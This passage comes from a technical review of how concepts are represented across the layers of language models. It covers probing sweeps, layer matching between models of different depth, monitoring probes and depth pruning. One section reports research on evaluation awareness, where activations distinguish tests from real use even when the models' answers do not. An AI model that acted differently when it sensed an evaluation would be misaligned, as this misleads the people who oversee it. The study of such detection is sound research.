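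Whether a model meets either threshold depends on how many layers it has. Suppose accuracy rises from 50% to 90% over a quarter of the model's depth, with each layer multiplying it by the same factor. In a 24-layer model, each layer improves accuracy by 10.3%, which counts as a jump. In a 40-layer model, each layer improves it by only 6.1%, so the same rise has no jumping point. In an 80-layer model, the improvement is 2.98% per layer, and the model seems to have converged while its accuracy is still climbing. Real profiles rise unevenly, but the bias would tend to make deeper models seem to converge earlier. Measuring the change over a fixed fraction of depth would avoid this bias.

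The formula for the converging point also has a problem. It selects the last layer that meets the 3% condition, which would be the final layer whenever a profile ends in a plateau. Jin and colleagues report earlier points, which suggests that they applied a different rule. Noise matters too, because the coin-flip test had only 100 items, so one answer changes the accuracy by a percentage point.

The researchers' main conclusion is that models represent simple concepts in early layers and complex ones in later layers. One dataset of common-knowledge claims is an exception. It was the second hardest of the nine datasets when they questioned three models directly, but probe accuracy on it levelled off in an early layer.

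Onset and peak can move in opposite directions as models grow. This happens in probes for 27 subjects from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, across 37 checkpoints from eight model families. Where a family's accuracy jumps abruptly with size, usable information appears at an earlier relative depth, while the peak and the centre of the profile move deeper. Whether a study concludes that larger models represent the subject earlier or later therefore depends on whether it measures onset or peak.

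The order in which concepts become readable is not always reliable either. In *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models*, Bouwens probed four models for 16 task categories. Changing how the activations were scaled reduced rank agreement with the original order to 0.29 or 0.10, depending on the method. Bouwens therefore reports only whether a category becomes readable early, in the middle or late.

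### Two peaks in 80-layer models

Reporting a single peak layer is especially misleading when a profile has two peaks. In the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B, probes on short texts can read how two objects are related or whether a four-word analogy is valid. Accuracy peaks first at layers 12–16, dips, and peaks again at layers 25–33. Qwen-2.5-72B, which also has 80 layers, shows the same pattern.

The gap between the two peaks is 9 layers, or 11% of the model's depth. In a 12-layer model, 11% is only 1.3 layers, so the pattern could hardly show up even if the model processed the text in the same way.

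The 28-layer Llama-3.2-3B is a better test, because the gap between the peaks would cover about three of its layers. It has a single peak, at layers 8–12 for relations and slightly later for analogies. At the same fractions of depth, the larger model's two peaks would fall at layers 4–6 and 9–12. The smaller model therefore seems to lack the first peak, though a shallow dip might not be visible across only three layers. DeepSeek-V2.5, a mixture-of-experts model with 236 billion parameters, does not show two peaks either, so size alone does not produce them.

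The dip is clearest in the outputs of the attention and MLP sublayers. The residual stream carries earlier outputs forward, which can fill in the dip, so a sweep of the stream alone may miss it. If the peaks are nearly equal, a little noise could move the reported peak by about 15 layers.

The second peak may involve information from the wider text. When about 100 words of filler separate the objects from the token the probe reads, readability in the residual stream peaks around layer 35, close to the second peak. Probes alone cannot test this idea, because they do not show what later layers do with the information.

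### Readable but not used

A probe may read a fact best at layer 30 even if the model last used it at layer 15, because the fact stays in the residual stream while later layers remove unrelated information. Changing the fact at layer 30 would then have no effect on the answer.

A late peak can also hide early computation. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* compared the logit lens with a small neural network probe on the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B. On a sequence-completion task, the probe passed its threshold of 50% accuracy at layer 1, but the logit lens did not reach even 10% until layer 19. The information was therefore present in some form 18 layers before the logit lens could decode it.

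Adding a probe's direction to a model may fail to control its behavior, even at the layer where the probe reads a concept best. Roy and colleagues tried to correct false answers by adding the probe's direction to the residual stream at the best layer for detection. They tested six strengths on each of seven models and corrected no answers. They changed only one token position and one layer at a time, so a broader intervention might have worked.

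Harada and Hamada changed the activations of neurons that responded selectively to a personality trait. At layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, where the probe was most accurate, this changed the probe's reading to the intended trait in more than 80% of cases for some traits. The same kind of intervention at that layer almost never changed the trait the model named in its answer. Changing neurons throughout the model changed the answer more often, with success rates of up to about 50%.

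Evaluation awareness may also need interventions at several layers. Nayan and colleagues found that steering multiple layers changed behaviour on three tasks, while random directions did not. When they rewrote prompts in ways that pushed the models' own classifications below chance, their probes still had an AUROC above 0.98, so the activations contained a distinction that the models' answers did not reflect.

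### Placing a monitoring probe

A monitoring probe alerts developers to a property, such as the harmfulness of a request, and does not need to control it. It can therefore work at a layer that has no causal effect, as long as the signal stays correlated with the property in real use.

A developer who chooses a probe's layer using a smaller model may miss the best layer by many layers but lose little performance. Scaling the best truth layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B by relative depth gives layer 51 of the 72B model, 13 layers before that model's best. Wu and Wei do not report how much this error lowers AUROC, but they found that using the last layer instead of the best one lowers it by 0.084 in the 0.5B model and 0.018 in the 72B model. A loss of 0.018 is still substantial, since the best probes on the 72B model are only about 0.06 from a perfect score.

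Other sweeps also suggest that a roughly correct depth can be enough to read a concept. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, the layer chosen in advance scored within 0.006 of the best layer for every model and concept. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on 24 classification tasks and found the best depth between 50% and 70% of the way through the model.

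They recommend probing at 60% of depth, using the rescaled copy of the residual stream that the MLP reads. Probing there improved accuracy by an average of 2.4 percentage points over probing the final layer's residual stream, which was 86% of the gain from the best location. Probing the residual stream itself at 60% of depth gained only about 0.5 points, so the choice of vector within a layer can matter more than the choice of layer. However, they derived the rule from the same nine models, none with more than 12 billion parameters, so its performance on an 80-layer model is unknown.

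Relative depth gives a reasonable first guess at which layer to probe, but there is little reason to rely on it when the larger model is available. The developer has to retrain the probe anyway, because the models' activations differ, and checking every layer takes little extra compute or storage. For Qwen2.5-72B, saving the last token's activations at all 80 layers takes about 1.3 megabytes per example at 16-bit precision, or 13 gigabytes for 10,000 examples. The developer can then train a probe on each layer and choose one using validation data.

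A probe that reads all the layers avoids having to choose one, but it needs more labels. Wu and Wei compared their single-layer probe with one that reads every token at every layer, which has 655,360 weights in the 72B model. With 32 labels, the single-layer probe's AUROC on that model was 0.28 higher. The all-layer probe moved ahead at 10,000 labels, but even with a million its lead was less than 0.005. For a rare kind of misuse with few known examples, a probe on one well-chosen layer is likely to work better.

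The training examples can matter far more than the layer. When Devbunova included both formats in both classes of training examples, the share of rewritten real messages that the probe mistook for evaluations fell from about 94% to between 5% and 7%, depending on the layer. A probe trained on the original examples would still detect multiple-choice questions rather than evaluations, even at exactly the corresponding layer of a larger model.

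## Matching the layers of a shallow model to those of a deep one

A probing sweep compares two models only at the layer where each best represents a chosen concept. Comparing every layer of one model with every layer of the other gives a full map between them and doesn't require choosing a concept first. If the layers correspond in order, the best matches form a diagonal across the map, and the diagonal's shape shows how to convert a layer number from one model to the other.

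### Shared neighbours

Wolfram and Schein made such maps for 24 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and 16 to 80 layers. They ran 2,048 web texts through each model and saved the activations at the last token after every layer. For each text, they found the ten other texts whose activations pointed in the most similar directions. Their similarity score for two layers is the average share of these ten neighbours that the layers have in common. The score works even if the models have different widths or store information in different directions.

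For a text about ice climbing, layer 10 of the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of the 42-layer Gemma-2-9B shared 7 of 10 neighbours. Many of these shared texts ended with a request to follow someone on Twitter. Layer 30 of the Llama model and layer 40 of the Gemma model shared 6 neighbours, but layers 10 and 30 of the Llama model had none in common. The neighbours therefore changed with depth within a model but were similar in the paired layers of the two models.

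These overlaps are far above chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that two unrelated sets of activations share on average k/(n − 1) of their k nearest neighbours among n texts. With ten neighbours and 2,048 texts, that is 0.5%, or about one shared neighbour for every 20 texts. The paper also warns that picking the best match from all pairs of layers inflates the similarity of deeper models. This bias is negligible here because, with so many texts, chance would almost never produce a score above 2%.

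The worked example compares layers at different relative depths. Layer 10 of the Llama model is at 0.31 and layer 20 of the Gemma model is at 0.48, while the same-fraction rule pairs layer 10 with layer 13. The high score shows that layers several places away from the proportional match can also be very similar, but one score does not establish that layer 20 is the best match.

### A broad diagonal

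Wolfram and Schein found a significant diagonal in the maps for all 276 pairs of models, with p-values of at most 0.0048 in the block-bootstrap test described earlier. For most pairs, none of the 100,000 scrambled maps had as strong a diagonal as the real one.

However, their definition of the diagonal is broad when the models differ in depth. If the shallower model has m layers and the deeper one n, the diagonal pairs layer j of the shallower model with every layer i of the deeper one that satisfies:

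j ≤ i ≤ j + n − m

For a 32-layer model and an 80-layer one, this region includes 49 of the 80 possible matches for each layer of the shallower model, or 61% of the map. The same-index rule gives the lower edge of the region, the same-distance rule gives the upper edge, and the same-fraction rule falls between them, so the test cannot identify the right rule. It is still strong evidence that layers correspond roughly in order.

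Wolfram and Schein report that the best-matching layers were not far from equal relative depth in any pair of models. This favours the same-fraction rule as a first approximation.

### Matched early layers and a stretched middle

The main exception appears when the models differ greatly in size. The early layers of Mistral-7B (32 layers) and Llama-3.1-70B (80 layers) match almost one to one, but many of Llama's middle layers correspond to only a few of Mistral's. The late layers all resemble one another, so the diagonal is fainter there. Wolfram and Schein call this pattern typical and say that the first 15 to 20 layers generally match one to one.

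The table shows how far this would be from proportional scaling. The last two columns assume that the remaining layers stretch evenly.

| Layer of Mistral-7B | Llama layer at the same fraction of depth | One-to-one for 15 layers | One-to-one for 20 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 25 | 10 | 10 |
| 15 | 37.5 | 15 | 15 |
| 20 | 50 | 34 | 20 |
| 26 | 65 | 57 | 50 |
| 32 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

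Under proportional scaling, each Mistral layer corresponds to 2.5 Llama layers. If the first 15 layers match one to one instead, each later Mistral layer corresponds to 3.8 Llama layers, or to 5 if the first 20 match. Proportional scaling and one-to-one matching differ most at the last matched layer, by 22.5 Llama layers if 15 match and by 30 if 20 match, or 28% and 38% of the Llama model's depth.

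Gaps that large are hard to reconcile with best matches at nearly equal relative depth, so the figure of 15 to 20 layers is probably only rough. It also cannot apply to every model, since a one-to-one match of 15 layers would leave only one other layer in the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B. The evidence from very deep models is narrow too, because all three 80-layer models in the study are 70-billion-parameter Llama models.

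Wolfram and Schein suggest that models of every size have to parse their input, while the middle layers may do more abstract work that a small model can compress. Lombardo and colleagues found that added layers mostly lengthen the middle phase, which fits this explanation.

*Semantic Convergence* (2025) gives some independent support. It compares the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B with the 42-layer Gemma-2-9B using sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The table compares some of the paper's strongest layer matches with the layers the three transfer rules predict.

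| Layer of Gemma-2-2B | Matching layer of Gemma-2-9B | Same-index rule | Same-fraction rule | Same-distance rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 18 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 10 | 22 |
| 14 | 19 | 14 | 23 | 30 |
| 22 | 39 | 22 | 36 | 38 |

The early matches follow the same-index rule, the middle one is closest to the same-fraction rule, and the late one is closest to the same-distance rule. A stretched middle would produce this pattern. But these are only four examples, and the middle match comes from a different similarity measure than the other three. The two measures also disagreed about which parts of the models were most alike.

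### Different inputs and instruction tuning

The diagonal depends on the input text. Wolfram and Schein found it with film reviews as well as with general web text. When they gave one model English book passages and the other the German translations, the diagonal was weak, and the two models' middle layers were more alike than their early or late ones.

With random strings of 100 characters, the diagonal disappeared. Early and late layers grouped strings by their last few characters, such as "Uc", so these layers all resembled one another across models. The middle layers did not, and they had little in common across models. A superficial feature of the input can therefore make layers at very different depths similar, so high similarity alone is poor evidence that two layers have the same role.

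Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, also changes how layers match between models. The original and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B matched closely at every depth on web text, but their late layers were much less similar on prompts designed to test instruction following. A researcher who compares a small base model with a large chat model could easily mistake the effect of tuning for an effect of depth.

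### Linear maps between two Qwen models

Csordás and colleagues used layer matching to ask whether a deeper model computes anything new. They chose the 28-layer Qwen2.5-1.5B and the 48-layer Qwen2.5-14B, which use the same tokenizer. For each of the 1,344 pairs of layers, they trained a linear map f to predict the larger model's activations from the smaller one's, and measured the relative error:

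error = ‖h(14B) − f(h(1.5B))‖ / ‖h(14B)‖

When Csordás and colleagues predicted the larger model's layers from the smaller model's, the error was lowest between layers at the same relative depth, although some ranges of layers were easier to predict than others. They conclude that the larger model probably spreads the same computation over more layers, in smaller steps. If it used its extra layers for new computation, those layers should be hard to predict from any layer of the smaller model, and only about 28 of the 48 layers would be predictable.

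This diagonal distinguishes the transfer rules better than the significance test does. For layer 14 of the smaller model, the three rules predict layers 14, 24 and 34 of the larger one. The best matches follow the rule that predicts layer 24, but this result comes from only one pair of models.

A controlled experiment supports the idea of stretching. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) trained transformers of different depths on the same artificial data, for which a known algorithm makes the best predictions in seven steps. Similarity changed from layer to layer in the same overall pattern at every depth, so the deeper transformers seemed to stretch the same steps over more layers. Below a minimum depth, the transformers' predictions got worse. A shallow model may therefore have no layer that matches a computation requiring more layers than it has.

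### New features that are small

The diagonal shows which layers match best, but it does not rule out new computation in the deeper model, because the relative error depends mostly on the largest parts of the activations.

Suppose a map has an error of 0.30, and the larger model then adds a feature that the smaller one lacks. If the feature is perpendicular to everything else and makes up 1% of the activation's squared length, the error rises only to about √(0.30² + 0.01), or 0.32. That change would be hard to see on a map of 1,344 cells, even if the larger model's answer depended on the feature.

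Important features can be this small. *Representation biases* (2025) describes a small network trained to output two unrelated properties of its input, one easy to compute and one hard. In the layer before the output, the easy property accounted for about ten times as much of the variance as the hard one, although the task required both. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) found that one easy feature can largely determine a similarity score even when the network also represents another feature. Computation that only a deep model can do is likely to produce hard features, the kind these measures are most likely to miss.

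Shared neighbours have a similar weakness, since a single conspicuous feature, such as a request to follow someone on Twitter, can determine which texts are close together. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) compared 16 models at their second-to-last layers by correlating the distances between texts in one model with the distances in another. The correlation was about 0.53 over all pairs of texts but only about 0.10 among the closest ones. Correlations usually fall when the range of distances is narrow, so disagreement between the models may not explain the whole drop.

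This is consistent with the high overlap in neighbours, because two models can agree on which ten texts are nearest while ranking those ten differently. Gröger and colleagues found the same combination when they compared vision models with language models. After they corrected for chance, the models still shared neighbours, but their local distances no longer agreed.

The choice of coordinates also matters, because models that behave alike can look less similar in their middle layers than they are. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, points out that a model could stretch some directions of its activations and compensate in later layers, which could change the nearest neighbours without changing the model's output. Across ten models, the distances between texts had an average rank correlation of 0.88 when Picozzi calculated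 them from next-token predictions, but 0.62 when he calculated them from middle-layer activations.

Stitching is a stricter test of what a linear map misses. The researcher runs text through the first layers of one model, maps the result into a second model's residual stream, and runs the second model's remaining layers to get a prediction. If the map loses a small feature that the later layers need, the prediction gets worse.

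*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) uses linear maps to stitch together small and large models from the same family. The stitched models predicted text nearly as well as the originals, but the maps could not recover the larger model's full performance. This suggests that the models share most features useful for ordinary prediction and that the larger one has something the smaller one lacks. The study chose its layers in advance, mostly from the middle of each model, so it does not show which layers match best.

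### Later studies

*Beyond Neural Incompatibility* (2025) found a similar diagonal between Llama 2 chat models of different sizes on programming problems. It used CKA, which compares the overall pattern of similarities between inputs.

In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) let a small network learn which layers correspond. They trained it in both directions between seven models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The learned maps generally kept the layers in order, but each layer drew on a band of neighbouring layers in the other model, and restricting it to a single layer worsened the results. When they mapped smaller models to larger ones, the correct match ranked first in 81% of cases, compared with 69% when they matched layers by relative depth instead.

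Neighbouring layers hold similar vectors, so combining them may simply reduce noise, and the band doesn't necessarily mean that several layers share one function. When larger models were mapped to smaller ones, matching by distance from the output and matching by relative depth each put the correct match first in 76% of cases. Relative depth did slightly better on the other three measures.

*Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (Shah and Khosla, 2025) reports a more direct disagreement, from six pairs of small Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models. Its method, which matches all the layers at once, produced a clear diagonal, but separate linear maps for each pair of layers did not. The linear maps still predicted new activations much better, with correlations of 0.69 to 0.85, against 0.38 to 0.56 for the joint method. If many layers give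 good predictions, the choice of the best one may be close to arbitrary.

The small number of texts could also explain the missing diagonal. Shah and Khosla fitted their maps on about 2,000 texts, fewer than the 3,072 dimensions of Llama-3.2-3B, which could make the choice of best layer unreliable.

Their joint method, however, favours a proportional diagonal by design. It gives every layer of a model the same total weight, so each layer of a 32-layer model must spread its weight over the equivalent of 2.5 layers of an 80-layer one. If the matches also stay in order, they must be proportional. The method therefore cannot show a pattern in which early layers match one to one and each middle layer of the shallow model matches several layers of the deep one, so its diagonal is weak evidence for the same-fraction rule.

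Even models of equal depth can be hard to match. In *Wiring Beats Blending*, Yenugula (2026) compared Pythia-1.4B with Pythia-410M, which both have 24 layers and the same training data. Linear maps between layers with the same number explained 84% of the variance in the smaller model's activations. CKA for these pairs was also high, averaging 0.88, but it was so high across the whole middle of the network that Yenugula did not rely on it.

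Before comparing models of different depths, researchers can test how accurately a similarity measure matches layers between models of the same depth. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) applies such a benchmark to GPT-2 small and medium, using several copies of the same model trained from different random starts. Layer 6 of one copy should match layer 6 of another, so the score is the share of layers that the measure matches correctly. A measure that is often off by three layers on 12-layer copies, a quarter of the model's depth, could not reliably distinguish proportional scaling from a stretched middle.

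## Removing blocks of layers: what pruning shows

If a deeper model spreads the same computation over more layers, as the layer-matching studies suggest, engineers should be able to remove many of those layers at once. They do this to make models faster and cheaper to run, a practice called depth pruning. In 2024, two papers reported that some models could lose a quarter to a half of their layers, mostly late ones, and still answer multiple-choice questions nearly as well. Later work often cites these papers as evidence that deep layers matter little.

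### How depth pruning works

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, pruned seven models in four steps.

1. They chose the number of layers to remove, n.
2. They ran sample text through the model and measured how much each possible block of n neighbouring layers turned the residual stream.
3. They removed the block that turned it least and passed the stream that had entered the block straight to the next layer.
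4. In some tests they then "healed" the model with a little extra training.

The turn across a block is an angle, scaled so that 0 means no change of direction and 0.5 means a right angle:

d = (1/π) × arccos( h(l) · h(l+n) / (‖h(l)‖ ‖h(l+n)‖) )

They measured d at the last token of each text, the only one whose vector depends on the whole text. If d is small, the layer after the gap receives a vector much like the one it received before pruning. Healing took 5,000 training steps on at most 328 million tokens of web text, compared with about 2 trillion tokens in Llama 2's original training.

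Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, scored each layer separately instead. Their Block Influence score is one minus the average cosine similarity between the stream before and after the layer:

BI(l) = 1 − average of cos(h(l), h(l+1))

They removed the layers with the lowest scores. In all four of their main models, these layers formed a single block, although the method did not require it. Counting from zero, the block was layers 21–29 of 32 in Llama 2 7B and layers 26–35 of 40 in Llama 2 13B. Its midpoint is at 80% of depth in the 7B model and 78% in the 13B model. This fits the same-fraction rule slightly better than the same-distance rule, but the two rules' predictions differ by less than two layers.

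A low score is weak evidence that a layer does nothing. The residual stream grows with depth, so a late layer changes its direction less than an early layer does, even if their outputs are equally large. Men and colleagues show that this happens in pre-norm networks before any training, so late layers would look the least important even then. If the layers' outputs were independent and equal in length, the score would be about 0.057 after 8 layers and 0.015 after 32.

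With a fixed cutoff for the score, more layers would also count as redundant in a deeper model. For small angles, the score is proportional to the square of the angle, so if the average angle is inversely proportional to the number of layers, a typical layer in an 80-layer model scores about a sixth as much as one in a 32-layer model.

The final layer is an exception. Removing it from Llama 2 7B raised perplexity from 7.60 to 13.37, and removing only its MLP raised it almost as much, to 12.35. Men and colleagues suggest that this MLP works as part of the output map. Gromov and colleagues also advise against removing the last layer.

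### Do deeper models tolerate more?

Gromov and colleagues measured what fraction of its layers each model could lose before its accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, collapsed to the level of guessing. They report a range for the Llama 2 family and a single figure for the first-generation Qwen models. The last column gives these as numbers of layers.

| Model | Layers | Share removable | Layers removable |
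|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 45–55% | 14–18 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 45–55% | 18–22 |
| Llama 2 70B | 80 | 45–55% | 36–44 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 35% | 11 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 25% | 8 |
| Qwen 7B | 32 | 20% | 6 |
| Qwen 14B | 40 | 20% | 8 |

They say that larger and deeper models are broadly more robust. This is true of the number of layers that can be removed, since Llama 2 70B could lose more layers than Llama 2 7B has. But the share of layers that can be removed hardly depends on depth. In Llama 2, it stays in the same range from 32 to 80 layers, while across the four models with 32 layers it varies from 20% to about half. The model family therefore predicts the removable share much better than the number of layers does.

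Men and colleagues removed about 25% of each Llama 2 model and tested it on five multiple-choice benchmarks, where guessing would score 35% on average. The 7B model (32 layers) kept 71% of its original margin above guessing, the 13B model (40 layers) kept 83% and the 70B model (80 layers) kept 84%. The 70B figure is less reliable because the results list identical scores for two of the benchmarks. Even if it is correct, nearly all the gain comes between 32 and 40 layers. The 13B model is also wider than the 7B model, so depth may not be the cause.

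*FoldGPT* (2024) concludes that smaller models have fewer redundant groups of layers. It required a cosine similarity above 0.8 across the group and found that TinyLlama could lose only two consecutive layers, fewer than Llama 2 7B or Gemma-2B. But TinyLlama has 22 layers and Gemma-2B has 18, so a lack of depth cannot explain the difference between those two.

In some very deep models, late layers matter more than early ones, apart from the first few. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) removed one layer at a time from two 80-layer models, one with ordinary pre-norm and one with a new design. Removing one of the first few layers raised perplexity above 10,000. After those, the damage increased with depth in both models. This test measured perplexity without healing, so it does not directly contradict the MMLU results for Llama 2 70B. But it shows that late layers are not necessarily expendable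 in an 80-layer model.

### Knowledge questions and mathematics

As more layers are removed, a model's MMLU score typically stays level and then drops suddenly, but other measures get worse much sooner. In the healed models, the loss on web text rose steadily with every layer removed, even where MMLU did not change. When Gromov and colleagues tested Llama 2 70B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, accuracy fell with any amount of pruning. They suggest that shallow layers are critical for storing knowledge and that deeper layers matter more for reasoning.

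Another possible explanation is that pruning harms any task with a long answer, because errors accumulate. Gromov and colleagues tested this by having the model reason in writing before answering MMLU questions, and the scores again stayed level at first. But even without pruning, this format scored only about 43%, compared with 69% for direct answers, so the written reasoning probably contributed little. HellaSwag is stronger evidence against this explanation, because it requires no written answer and its scores still fell immediately.

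The contrast is even larger in Men and colleagues' results. The table shows scores before and after removing roughly a quarter of each model. In XSum, the model summarizes a news article in one sentence.

| Model | Layers | MMLU | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 45.4 → 44.0 | 19.4 → 0.7 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | 32 | 53.9 → 45.8 | 20.8 → 0.04 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 55.0 → 54.7 | 23.5 → 17.6 |
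| Baichuan 2 13B | 40 | 59.5 → 52.1 | 25.0 → 15.1 |

The two smaller models almost completely lost the ability to summarise, while the larger two kept 75% and 61% of their scores. This is the best evidence here that larger models tolerate pruning better, because the pattern appears in two model families. But the larger models are also wider and lost a slightly smaller share of their layers, so it's not clear that depth explains the difference.

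Multiple-choice tests can miss severe damage because the model only has to rank the right option above the others. In a compressed version of Llama 2 7B, removing nine layers raised perplexity from 8.0 to 40.8, an increase in loss of 1.6 nats per token, while MMLU accuracy barely changed, from 43.2% to 43.4%.

### How the test changes which layers matter

Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed one layer at a time from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and scored them on the same MMLU questions in different ways. When they compared the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers, only the earliest layers mattered much. When the model had to generate its answer, removing middle and late layers also caused large drops. The questions and the model were the same, so the difference came from the scoring.

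The important layers also changed with the task.

| Task | Model | Scoring | Where removal did most harm | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up a value by its key | Llama 3.1 8B | Probabilities | First few layers | 80 points |
| HellaSwag | Llama 3.1 8B | Probabilities | Early layers | 30 points |
| MathQA, multiple-choice maths | Llama 3.1 8B | Probabilities | Early and middle layers | 6 points |
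| GSM8K | Qwen3 8B | Generated answer | Several layers, including 6, 23 and 35 | Over 50 points |

Song and colleagues' results better support the broader claim that reasoning needs layers throughout the model than their own conclusion that it relies heavily on deeper layers. Of the three layers they name for Qwen3 8B, layer 6 is early and layer 35 is the last of 36, and the last layer is often critical for other tasks too. In Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K accuracy was most sensitive to early and middle layers.

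Training can change this pattern without changing the number of layers. A version of Llama 3.1 8B that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its R1 reasoning model was more accurate on GSM8K and slightly more robust to losing late layers, but it was still vulnerable to losing early and middle layers.

Song and colleagues removed one layer at a time, while Gromov and colleagues removed blocks. This could explain why their HellaSwag results appear to conflict, with Gromov and colleagues finding that any amount of pruning hurt. Each late layer could be replaceable by its neighbours even if the model needs some of them. XSum shows a similar contrast. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and found that, for most layers, removing that layer alone barely affected XSum performance.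 Men and colleagues' 7B models failed on the same task after losing nine layers.

A generated answer can also be wrong because of repetition or bad formatting rather than bad reasoning. To separate these causes, Shrestha and colleagues gave models short sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checked only the first token of the answer. Removing single layers near the middle of Llama 3.1 8B still reduced accuracy substantially. In one longer solution, a pruned model set up the problem correctly but calculated 32 × 6 as 364. Pruning had therefore damaged the models' arithmetic, in addition to any effect on their writing.

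### Long chains of reasoning

Small errors matter more when a solution has many steps. Suppose pruning lowers the chance of getting each step right from 99.9% to 99%, and the model never corrects a mistake. This hardly affects a one-step answer, but it lowers the chance of completing 100 steps correctly from 90% to 37%. So a layer can look unimportant on questions that take few steps and still be necessary for questions that take many.

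Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, pruned two reasoning models and varied how many tokens they could write before answering, from 512 to 8,192. With one of its 36 layers removed, Qwen3 8B still largely benefited from longer reasoning. With two or three removed, its accuracy fell sharply and extra tokens no longer helped much, although its MMLU accuracy declined only gradually over the same range of removals. s1.1-7B, which has 28 layers, was already badly impaired after losing one.

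In many of the failures, the model looped, which Wang and colleagues defined as repeating some sequence of 30 tokens at least ten times in a response. In Qwen3 8B, the share of looping responses rose from 10% to 40% after they removed the layer with the lowest Block Influence, and to 100% after they removed two layers. Merging neighbouring layers instead of deleting them caused few such loops in this model, but it still disrupted long reasoning. Neither changing how randomly the model chose its words nor penalising repetition restored its accuracy.

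The AIME24 benchmark has only 30 problems, so small differences on it are unreliable even when averaged over three runs. The collapse is much larger than that uncertainty, and it also occurred on a set of 500 maths problems. Wang and colleagues removed each layer of s1.1-7B in turn and found that almost every one contributed to long reasoning.

The size of the damage in deeper models is unknown. Two layers are 5.6% of the depth of a 36-layer model, so a comparable test of an 80-layer model would remove four or five.

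### What healing repairs

Healing can make very different pruning choices look equally good. Gromov and colleagues also tried a simpler method on Llama 2 70B, removing the deepest layers except the last without measuring any angles. This damaged the model far more than removing the block with the smallest angle, but after healing the two methods gave similar results. They infer that the extra training repairs the mismatch where the remaining layers join, rather than teaching the model new knowledge.

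On other tasks, healing also trains the remaining layers to do what the model could no longer do after pruning. Shrestha and colleagues removed 25% of the layers from three models, then trained each pruned model on the original model's solutions to the GSM8K training problems. Without this training, the pruned Llama scored 0.9% and the pruned Qwen 2.1%.

| Model | Original GSM8K accuracy | Best accuracy after healing | Share recovered |
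|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 51.5% | 65% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 89.4% | 65.2% | 73% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.1% | 11.3% | 25% |

The recovered accuracy measures how well the remaining layers can learn to replace the removed ones, which may still have been necessary in the original model. More training might recover more accuracy, so the remaining loss does not prove that replacement is impossible.

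Large amounts of retraining have not always restored the lost performance. Men and colleagues replaced the removed layers of Llama 2 7B with small MLPs and trained on 50 billion tokens, but the model's XSum score rose only from 0.7 to 4.9. Shrestha and colleagues tested a published model made by removing half the layers of Llama 3.1 8B and then training on about 94 billion tokens. It scored 13% on simple arithmetic, compared with 58% for the original. They treat this only as suggestive evidence, because the model differs from their own pruned models in the share of layers removed, how those layers were chosen and how it was retrained. The published model's developers also reported better results after further training that included maths and code.

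Healing can also hide a problem. When Wang and colleagues trained their pruned models on 10,000 worked solutions, the word-for-word loops almost disappeared, but some responses still repeated themselves in different words. Accuracy improved but stayed well below its original level, and the gap widened as the models wrote more.

Which layers are best to remove, and therefore seem "least important", also depends partly on the repair method. Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, evaluated about 53,000 pruned models from four families, covering every combination of layer groups. The best groups to remove were in separate parts of the model when there was no repair, but formed a single block when a linear map replaced the missing layers.

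### Redundant layers and idle layers

A layer can be removable because it does nothing or because other layers can do the same work. Suppose three layers can each supply a fact and the model needs only one of them. Removing any one or two does no harm, but removing all three loses the fact. Testing one layer at a time would make all three look unnecessary, while removing larger and larger blocks would show a sudden drop when the third is gone. The sharp fall in MMLU scores could have this cause, but it could also occur if the correct option's lead shrinks steadily until a wrong option overtakes it.

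Pruning experiments cannot easily separate these cases, and different selection methods identify different layers as redundant. In *No Free Swap*, Garcia (2026) compared several measures on Qwen3 8B. The similarity measure CKA selected layer 7, and removing that layer raised perplexity by 9.6%. A test based on swapping two layers selected layer 17, and removing that one raised perplexity by only 2.5%. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026) found that the selected layers also changed with the sample text and the score that pruning was meant to preserve. It concludes that redundancy depends on these choices and is not a fixed property of the network.

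Researchers can also train a network to tolerate pruning. Rout, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, Many Depths*, added a penalty to the training of vision transformers, which process images. The penalty is the squared difference between each layer's update and the average update:

penalty = Σ ‖update(l) − average update‖²

It is zero only if every layer moves the stream by the same distance in the same direction. Rout and colleagues then removed layers from the end of the network and repeated the last remaining layer's update once for each layer removed.

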